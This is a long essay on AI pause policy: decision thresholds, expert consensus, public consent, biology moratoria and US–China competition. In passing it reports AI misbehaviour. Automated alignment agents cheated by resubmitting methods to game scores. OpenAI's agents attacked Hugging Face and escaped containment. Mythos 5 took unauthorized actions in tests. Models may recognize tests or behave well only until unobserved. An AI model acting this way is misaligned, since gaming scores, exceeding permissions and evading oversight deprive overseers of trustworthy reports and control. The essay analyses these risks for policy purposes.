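AI may be able to do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and used the model's score to plan the next attempt. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program checked that each model had kept its general abilities.

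The best methods worked for all ten failures, including on a test the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the best human idea closed 20 percent. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The 28 people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In an early trial on a larger model, an agent raised the alignment score of an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 to 65 percent in about 60 hours, close to the 72 percent that Anthropic's full training achieved.

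These results make a pause look more productive, since researchers could try hundreds of fixes in the time they once needed for a few. But the agents can only work on failures that somebody can already measure. The most dangerous failures may be ones that nobody has seen, or that appear only after days of work, and Chen and colleagues worry that progress on these will lag behind capabilities. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. Such cheating is easy to spot when there is a score to check, but much harder in research that depends on judgement.

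AI is still poor at that kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of safety research proposals for which experienced researchers had a clear preference. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model tested, chose the same proposal 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for another human. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and the margin of error was about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents' abilities. Automated researchers might therefore fix the known failures quickly while humans still had to decide what else to look for.

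### Scientific consensus

Human researchers also disagree about what is worth doing. Baig and colleagues estimated that two researchers in the TASTE study would prefer the same proposal only 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals. After discussion, counting only strongly held judgements, the figure rose to 68 percent. Judging a research proposal is different from judging whether a system is safe, but researchers who disagree this often about proposals are probably not close to consensus on safety.

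Other sciences have defined their thresholds in several ways. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only when chance alone would produce so strong a result about once in 3.5 million times. Two separate experiments reached that standard for the Higgs boson in 2012. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, attaches words to probabilities instead. In 2001 it judged it "likely", meaning at least 66 percent, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised its judgment of human influence to "very likely" (90 percent) in 2007 and "extremely likely" (95 percent) in 2013. Also in 2013, John Cook and colleagues measured agreement directly by reading the abstracts of about 12,000 climate papers. Of the abstracts that took a position on whether humans were causing global warming, 97 percent agreed that they were.

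The physicists' rule would not work for superintelligence, because nobody can repeat the experiment millions of times. The IPCC's approach fits better, because its experts combine many kinds of evidence into a probability. A similar panel for AI could estimate the same risk every year, such as the chance that a proposed system would cause a catastrophe. Opponents could agree to lift their opposition when 90 percent of the panel put that chance below a stated level.

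By that standard, consensus is a long way off. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 percent, about 200 times the 0.024 percent threshold, and named experts' estimates range from near 0 to near 100 percent. The IPCC took 12 years to raise its confidence from 66 to 95 percent, on a question where scientists could share nearly all their data. AI companies keep much of the best evidence secret. If most panel members could not see what METR saw at Anthropic, their agreement would mostly reflect trust in METR.

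The 2025 superintelligence statement also calls for consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely, not just that they could. A scientist might be sure that a method works and still doubt that a company in a race would use it properly. An expert on neural networks has no special knowledge of how companies behave, so the panel would also need people who study regulation and industrial accidents. Alternatively, opponents could ask scientists only whether a method works, and rely on licensing and inspection to make sure companies follow it.

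### Public consent

Agreement among experts would not mean that the public had consented. According to Hardin, the Future of Life Institute's poll found that 64 percent of Americans wanted to wait for scientific agreement on superintelligence, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, describes the 64 percent as people who oppose creating superintelligence "at least until" it is proven safe and controllable. That wording can include people who would never accept it, even if scientists agreed that it was safe. The poll also does not support the claim by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent who endorse unregulated development, but the others may want a regulated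 race or have no opinion.

None of these figures measures how much risk people would accept. A more useful poll would offer a specific choice, such as building a system now with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone or building it in ten years with a 0.1 percent chance, and include the number of people likely to die of disease during the wait. People who accept superintelligence because they think it is safe have not consented to a 1 percent risk, so it makes sense to ask for the public's consent only after experts have estimated the risk.

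Americans also cannot consent for everybody else. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that the institute had asked humanity whether AI developers' plans were acceptable and that the developers had not. But the institute's poll covered only the United States. If 64 percent of Americans wanted to go ahead, they would be less than 3 percent of the people at risk.

A worldwide vote would help with that, but the losing side would still not have consented. If 90 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people voted yes, 820 million would face a risk they had refused. Nine patients on a ward cannot enroll the tenth in a drug trial, because each person's consent covers only that person. Governments do impose some risks on people who voted against them, such as those from roads and power stations. We usually accept this because the risks are limited, the people exposed to them share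 in the benefits, and a later majority can reverse the decision, which would be impossible after extinction.

Majority support cannot waive the objections of people who refuse the risk. It can show that nobody made the decision for a company's private benefit and that people had a fair chance to stop it. An opponent who demands more, such as the agreement of every person on Earth, sets a condition that is impossible to meet. It is better to treat a vote as necessary but not sufficient. The risk would still have to be low enough, and the benefits great enough, to justify imposing that risk on the people who voted no.

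### Can anyone ever meet these conditions?

In practice, conditional pacifists oppose every modern war, because none meets their condition. A critic could say that people who would accept superintelligence once it is safe are in the same position, because they might never accept that any system is safe.

Ball criticized the 2025 statement on similar grounds. According to the Center for AI Safety, he and others objected that it lacked detail about how a moratorium would work, and the writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defense of a two-line statement, but someone still has to work out those details.

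A stronger reply is that a condition is real if its supporters can describe the evidence that would meet it and a way to get that evidence. Universal consent fails this test, and so does literal proof of safety, since nobody can state the theorem that would have to be proved. Consensus passes if its supporters name a panel, a question and the level of agreement required. A safety case passes in part. Reviewers can describe what they would want to know about hidden misalignment, and researchers could try to find out by testing interpretability methods on models with planted flaws. But they do not yet have a substitute for the weeks of safe public use that METR relied on.

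Conditional opposition must also allow researchers to gather the evidence that would lift it. Opposing only superintelligence leaves them free to study the strongest models that fall short of it, but opposing all frontier training would stop them from finding out whether their methods work on stronger models. PauseAI's proposal to approve training runs that people can show to be safe would reduce this problem, but it could be circular if showing that a run is safe requires the knowledge that the run was supposed to provide. Approving small steps in capability, each with its own safety case, would avoid this circularity if abilities do not jump too far between steps.

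In another respect, the test is too strict. Someone in 1910 could sincerely have refused to fly across the Atlantic until airplanes were safe, without being able to describe how aircraft are certified today. The test is therefore better at showing whether a condition is useful than whether the person who holds it is sincere. A better sign of sincerity is whether partial evidence changes the person's view at all. Astra's behavior on the hardest ExploitGym problems should slightly reduce an opponent's worry about attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and the institute's results should restore some of that worry. Someone whose view no such result could change is an absolute opponent, whatever conditions they state.

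Conditional pacifism and conditional opposition to AI also differ in why their conditions are hard to meet. Wars kill bystanders because of how weapons work and where people live, and more research into past wars won't change that. The main obstacle to showing that AI is safe is ignorance, which research can reduce, though perhaps not enough. If no evidence could distinguish a safe superintelligence from one that behaves well only until it no longer has to, anyone who opposes building superintelligence until it is shown to be safe would have to remain opposed indefinitely. That opposition would still be conditional, because it would end if somebody found a way to tell the two apart.

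## Deciding while the evidence is incomplete

Researchers may need years to find evidence that distinguishes a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one, if they can find it at all. Until then, anyone who favors or opposes a pause risks either stopping work on a safe system or allowing an unsafe one to be built.

### A probability at which to pause

Suppose that a needless pause costs B and that building an unsafe system costs L. If the probability of danger is p, pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because the pause is needless only if the system is safe. Building has an expected cost of pL. Pausing is cheaper when

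p > B ÷ (B + L).

If L is 99 times B, the threshold is 1 percent, so someone who puts the danger at 5 percent should pause until new evidence lowers that estimate to 1 percent. This means lowering the odds of danger from 1:19 to 1:99, which takes evidence about 5.2 times (99 ÷ 19) as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. A passed test would be strong enough if 95 percent of safe systems passed it and only 18 percent of unsafe ones did. Nobody knows the pass rate for unsafe systems among today's models, since an unsafe model might recognize the test.

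People who agree on the probability that a system is unsafe can still disagree about how high that probability must be to justify a pause. If a year's delay would lead to 20 million deaths and an unsafe system would kill everyone, the threshold is again 0.24 percent. For someone who thinks an unsafe system would do only ten times as much harm as a needless pause, the probability would have to exceed 9 percent.

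The rule also assumes that a pause removes the danger. When Sanders called for an immediate pause, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" (Tech Times UK, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'*, 2026). If a pause would remove only a tenth of the danger, the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent, and the person who estimates 5 percent should let the company build. Patel argues that a pause could even make an AI takeover more likely. If so, no level of danger would justify pausing.

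### Why a pause should start and end at different levels

A single threshold works badly if changing policy causes large losses. With L at 99, pausing beats building by 100p − 1, measured in units of B. Suppose that every change of policy loses half of B, because companies have to dismiss or rehire staff and governments have to write new rules. Starting a pause is then worthwhile only if p is above 1.5 percent, and ending one only if p is below 0.5 percent. Between those levels, the best policy is the one already in force. To support ending a pause, a person who starts at 5 percent would need evidence that is about 10.5 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous, instead of the 5.2 times needed if changing policy lost nothing.

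The gap therefore favors whichever side's policy is adopted first. If the loss from changing policy were as large as B, no evidence, not even proof that the system was safe, could justify ending a pause.

Noisy evidence makes frequent switching more likely. If new tests moved a regulator's estimate back and forth between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, a single threshold of 1 percent would make companies stop or restart after every report. An ideal reasoner would give each noisy report little weight, so the estimate would swing less. Real regulators may overreact to the latest result, so they have reason to set a wider gap between the thresholds for stopping and restarting, or to wait for two results that agree.

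Noise does more damage when several developers decide separately. Suppose a system is too dangerous to build, but each of five companies has a 20 percent chance of judging it safe enough. If their errors are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them builds it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) compares this to an auction, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Similarly, before building, a developer could require a lower estimate of danger than the simple rule does, without consulting its rivals.

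### Precaution, worst cases and open options

All this requires a number for p. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that anyone can supply one, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". People who agree with them could use a rule that doesn't need a probability.

Precautionary principles are the best-known rules for deciding while evidence is incomplete. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This permits early action but does not specify how much. Stronger versions forbid an activity until somebody has shown that it is safe. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) makes a similar plea to AI developers, admitting that nobody knows whether advanced models will take control but asking for "clear evidence that the systems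 are safe" before AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precautionary principles forbid everything, including the precautions. A pause could also cause serious and irreversible harm, since people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. Ralston answers that specialized models can provide the cures. That is a good answer if true, but it relies on an estimate of what specialized models can do, and the precautionary principle was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

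This objection does not rule out a more modest form of precaution. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues that the bar for taking an extreme risk seriously should be low, and criticizes the journal *Nature* for dismissing warnings about AI as "fearmongering narratives" when it could not have had the expertise to be so sure. The simple rule supports this. If investigating a danger costs a hundredth as much as a needless pause and would prevent the same loss, the threshold is 0.01 percent for investigating, compared with 1 percent for pausing.

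But many hypotheses meet a low probability threshold. If L is a million times B, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-million chance of being true would justify stopping an industry, and people can invent such hypotheses faster than anyone can check them. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025) discusses this problem, usually called "Pascal's mugging", and recommends looking for other hypotheses with similar or higher expected losses before acting on any one of them. This is a fair objection to banning a technology over a far-fetched danger, but it has little force against someone who puts the probability of the danger from AI at 5 percent.

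Another rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of building is extinction and the worst result of waiting is a poorer world, the rule favors waiting. The economist John Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by this rule, because a New Yorker offered a much better job in Chicago would have to refuse it in case the plane crashed. Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, had restricted it to cases where people can't rely on probabilities, care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Building superintelligence plausibly meets the first and third conditions, but it doesn't meet the second for anyone who, like Bostrom, hopes for centuries of extra life. And if waiting could also end in extinction, maximin favors neither option, because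 their worst outcomes are the same.

The best alternative is to keep options open while there is something to learn. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this can justify delaying an irreversible project even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. Suppose the danger is 0.9 percent, just under the threshold, so the simple rule says to build. With L at 99 times B, building has an expected loss of 0.89B. If waiting a year loses 0.1B and the year's research is certain to reveal whether the system is safe, waiting has a much smaller expected loss. If the research might fail, waiting is still worthwhile as long as the research has more than about an 11 percent chance of success.

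This argument is consistent with the simple rule, since it includes the same losses and adds the chance of learning something. It fails if nobody learns anything while waiting, or if waiting also rules out an option.

### The evidence dilemma

The first International AI Safety Report (January 2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave it unprepared, or too late, if capabilities jump. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, titled his essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026).

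Some researchers and politicians want governments to wait. Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in 2024 that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill that year, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until people understand which risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

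Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence favors inaction, because the available evidence is biased toward reassurance. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens, just as the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

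Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's defense in the 1960s, and the wording is very similar. But by 1965 large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. A request for more evidence that was a stalling tactic for tobacco could therefore be reasonable for AI. Their complaint that five of Bommasani's group had undisclosed ties to industry is a good reason to check the group's argument, but doesn't refute it.

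Their better argument is that some rules produce evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They list 15 process measures, such as registering large models with the government, paying outsiders to assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Because such measures reduce ignorance, ignorance is a reason to adopt them now. Their answer to developers who fear that this information will lead to stricter rules is that it would do so only by persuading people.

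The two sides are closer on this point than they sound. Bommasani's group also wanted a registry, testing and incident reports, but did not specify what regulators should do about any of them. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the law should require developers to produce the evidence.

A pause, however, is substantive regulation, and Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone such regulation. Their paper therefore supports reporting requirements much more than it supports a pause. Reporting requirements would also leave part of the dilemma unresolved. If the decisive evidence about a superintelligence can exist only after somebody has built one, reporting cannot provide it in time.

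### Which findings would change minds?

It would help to know what evidence people are waiting for. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find questions whose answers would change their minds. Eleven were skeptics, including nine "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events, and the other 11 were AI experts worried about catastrophe. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

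The skeptics and the worried group forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, by 2100. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, though not always because of the skeptics' arguments. Three of the six who lowered their estimates cited the attention AI risk had received after GPT-4's release.

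Participants then estimated how their forecasts would change if certain things happened by 2030.

| Finding by 2030 | Worried group, if it happens | Worried group, if not | Skeptics, if it happens | Skeptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| AI kills large numbers of people twice, and more the second time | 17% | 23.4% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
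| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 6% | 32.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 23.8% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Governments enforce an international pause of at least six months | 9% | 21.8% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

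The skeptics were waiting to see whether AI would do something dangerous, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment. For both groups, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question in the top row would bring the groups closest together, but they expected its answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. That question remains open until the end of 2030. The attack on Hugging Face is relevant but does not settle it, because the answer also depends on whether models can copy themselves and avoid being switched off.

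No finding in the study would have brought the worried group's median below the 1 percent threshold. Even a solution to alignment, which would have lowered it the most, would have left it at 2 percent. A few alarming findings would have raised the skeptics' median to about 1 percent. The ratio of L to B matters more than any of this evidence. If an unsafe system would do 999 times as much harm as a needless pause, the threshold is 0.1 percent, and even the skeptics' final estimate is high enough to justify pausing. One skeptic said that a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance of losing most of humanity were both "too damn high", so they should get the same response.

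This evidence is weak because there were only 22 participants, and they spent ten minutes or less on most of the conditional forecasts. They spent longer on the row about deaths, where the worried group's estimate fell if AI killed people, perhaps because they expected governments to respond. In a quicker forecast on a similar question, the group's estimate rose to 37 percent. Participants also considered each finding separately, so we don't know how they would react to several at once.

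Some of the disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40 percent among the worried and 30 percent among the skeptics. The skeptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, and one experiment is unlikely to change either habit.

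Neither side has earned more trust through better predictions so far. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 people. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Accuracy over three years may be a poor guide to accuracy about 2100.

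A more recent survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, suggests that fast progress in AI would itself change many minds. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median was 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the 2023 study, most questions about AI's abilities had mattered little. The results don't contradict each other, since the survey used different forecasters and a much more extreme scenario. Together they suggest that specific milestones, such as AI solving new mathematics problems, change people's estimates less than a general acceleration would.

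### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

The case for waiting is strongest if people can end the wait. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions with no predictable end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could write an indefinite pause into law, keep extending a temporary one, or make the rules so strict that nobody can comply. Barnett thought a temporary pause would naturally be extended if developers had to prove that their systems were safe, since he saw no way to prove it. Companies would also accumulate better chips during the pause, so ending it could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, giving governments another reason to keep it in place.

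To add this worry to the simple rule, suppose that a needless temporary pause does 1 unit of harm, a needless permanent ban does 20 and an unsafe system does 99.

| Chance that the pause becomes permanent | Expected cost of a needless pause | Danger that justifies pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 10.5 | 9.6% |

Someone who puts the danger at 5 percent should still pause if the chance that a temporary pause becomes permanent is below about 22 percent. They should pause if that chance is 10 percent, for example, but not if it is 50 percent. Barnett's range was for society imposing an indefinite pause at all, not for a given temporary pause becoming permanent, but it shows how much the decision depends on this number.

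Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, thinks the number is low. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares people who fear never restarting to someone who is on fire and refuses to have the fire put out for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people will not forget about it. She also considers the stakes of regulating too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little. She directly answers Barnett's argument, though her post does not mention him.

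It does not fully answer him, because a society can remember a technology and still be unable to restart it. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, and that a pause would end that enthusiasm and probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little funding. Progress would then come only from the slow improvement of computer chips. The delay would be long, but it need not be permanent. Barnett reports that the price of computation has halved every two to three years. At that rate, if investment fell by 90 percent and never recovered, cheaper chips would make up the difference in about seven to ten years.

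Barnett also worries that, as training becomes cheaper, only a worldwide police state could maintain a long pause. The entrepreneur Max Hodak raised a similar objection in November 2026, after Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, quotes Hodak saying that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". This objection is weaker against a pause of a few years than against one of decades, because frontier training still needs enormous numbers of chips.

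Barnett accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe, but found the arguments for catastrophe too abstract and removed from how real systems behave. That complaint was reasonable in 2023. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened it, though one attack by misbehaving agents falls far short of showing that catastrophe is imminent.

### Three moratoria in biology

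Barnett distinguishes moratoria that people soon lifted from those that became lasting bans. Biology has examples of both.

| Moratorium | Condition for lifting it | Who judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Mostly scientists in the field | Largely lifted within a year, with safety rules |
| New US funding for some gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | A new federal policy | The US government, with expert advice | Lifted after three years, with case-by-case review |
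| Clinical use of human germline editing | Safety and broad social consensus | Nobody in particular | Still in force in most countries |

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different sources. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the scientists feared that dangerous organisms would escape from laboratories. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories used containment suited to the risk, including bacteria too weak to survive outside. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. By 1982, Americans with diabetes could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

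The scientists lifted most of the moratorium because they thought they could contain the organisms, not because they had shown them to be harmless. Containment was the easier of their two conditions to meet. An AI pause that required only containment would also be easier to end than one that required safe dispositions. But AI agents, unlike weakened bacteria, can look for ways to escape, and OpenAI's agents escaped their containment in 2026. The scientists who judged the risks also wanted to do the experiments, and the same conflict of interest makes developers' judgements of AI suspect. The scientists' decision has held up well, but one good result is little evidence that researchers can generally judge their own work.

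Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. After accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding in October 2014 for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. An advisory board studied the risks, and the National Institutes of Health ended the pause in December 2017, once the government had a process for reviewing proposals. The condition for ending the pause was that rules existed, as in the pause that Sanders and Casar propose. Meeting that condition did not settle whether the research was worth the risk, and President Trump suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again in May 2025.

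Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in a way that children can inherit. At an international summit in December 2015, the organizers declared that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus". These conditions are very similar to those in the 2025 superintelligence statement, and equally vague about who would decide whether they had been met. The summit allowed laboratory research to continue, so scientists could still learn about safety. But since late 2015 the US Congress has used its annual budget laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any clinical trial of germline editing, however good the evidence becomes.

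This case only partly supports Barnett. Few people need germline editing, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen embryos instead, so nobody has pushed hard to lift the limits. Scientists, and before long companies, were eager to use recombinant DNA. AI has far more money invested in it than either, which supports Grace. Nuclear power is a better example for Barnett, since it was valuable and had a large industry. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and closed its last reactors in 2023. But its parliament had already voted for a phase-out in 2002, so the moratorium revived an old policy more than it created a new one.

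Three cases cannot establish a probability, but a pause on AI seems unlikely to last forever just because nobody remembered to end it. A more realistic risk is a vague condition that nobody is appointed to judge. An expiry date would keep the pause from lasting indefinitely, but it would also make a mistaken clearance more likely. If a pause needed renewal every year and lawmakers failed to renew it one time in ten for reasons unrelated to safety, it would have a 41 percent chance of lapsing within five years. Opponents who think the danger from AI is high should therefore prefer a pause that continues until a named body ends it, and a law that requires that body to hear new evidence every year.

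## If other companies and countries keep building

A country can pause AI development only at companies under its own laws, and a company can pause only its own work. Pacifists face a similar problem, because refusing to fight does not stop an attacker. Bazargan, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Igor Primoratz, calls absolute and conditional pacifism "dangerously otherworldly in the face of utterly unrestrained oppression or aggression".

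The parallel objection to stopping AI is that if careful developers stop, careless ones will take their place. People would still face the danger, and probably a greater one. The developers who worried most about it would have no frontier models to study and little influence over the rest of the industry. An authoritarian government might also take the lead. Anthropic describes a possible 2028 in which such regimes shape the rules for AI and the best models "enable automated repression at scale". Someone can make this objection without thinking that AI is safe, because it matters more who builds AI the more dangerous it is.

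The objection combines three claims: that rivals would continue, that their systems would be more dangerous, and that stopping would not influence them. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some are better supported than others.

### Would rivals continue?

In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

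China has the means to continue. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable Chinese model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between downloadable and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer.

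A three-month lead allows little time for stopping alone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls slowing down to work on safety without falling behind "burning a lead". Such a slowdown can last only as long as the lead does, and Amodei wants an extra year or two.

Chinese officials reacted badly to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. In December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI,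 told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026).

American politicians reason similarly. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the US would lose its edge over China.

These statements are good evidence that China will not slow down because Americans ask it to. They are weaker evidence about a deal that would bind both countries, because Amodei had not offered one on equal terms. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he warned in his essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and called for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. China's state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

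The Chinese government does not think AI is harmless either. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes an essay from the same weekend in which China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the regime. Two weeks later, China's ambassador in Washington said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). An ambassador's remark does not commit China to anything, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that China would refuse every limit.

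### Would their systems be more dangerous?

A rival's system could be more dangerous if it were more likely to escape human control or if its owners would use it for worse purposes. The evidence from 2026 gives little reason to assume that American developers are more careful than their rivals. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorized actions in the UK institute's tests. Showing that Chinese systems are harder to control would require running both countries' models through the same tests and inspecting their developers equally closely.

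The leading Chinese developers differ in letting people download their models, so they can't enforce their safety filters. This is a good reason to expect more misuse by criminals, but it doesn't show that the models are more likely to act against their developers.

It is reasonable to worry about what an authoritarian government would use frontier AI for, though the size of the danger is hard to judge. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why we should assume that the US would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

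That last question is the hardest for supporters of a race, because winning protects people from an authoritarian government only if the winner can control what it has built. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who make a similar point, that no winner can escape AI's risks. They have an obvious interest in telling Americans not to race, but that does not affect whether they are right.

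### Would stopping influence them?

The claim that stopping would have no influence is the weakest of the three. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models, or train new models on their outputs. ABC News reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation.

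If the agencies are right, an American slowdown would slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. Suppose Chinese developers would progress at half their present speed without American models to copy. If American companies stopped completely, China would then need six months to close a three-month gap. If the United States paused alone, its lead would therefore last longer than the size of the gap suggests, but not for years.

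Anyone who says that China is catching up by copying cannot also say that China would be unaffected if there were less to copy.

Companies also respond to one another's example, as OpenAI did when it followed Anthropic in accepting outside evaluators. But a company gives up far less by accepting evaluators than by stopping, so this is only modest evidence that rivals would follow a company that stopped.

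Whether rivals would follow depends partly on what they would gain by racing. Carlsmith objects to the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In his illustration, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if our country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, we should too, because that lowers the risk from 60 percent to 50. If the rival holds back, we should as well, because rushing would raise the risk from 10 percent to 50. This resembles a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do.

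On these figures, a country that cared only about avoiding extinction would not need much trust. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is safer when

10q + 60(1 − q) < 50,

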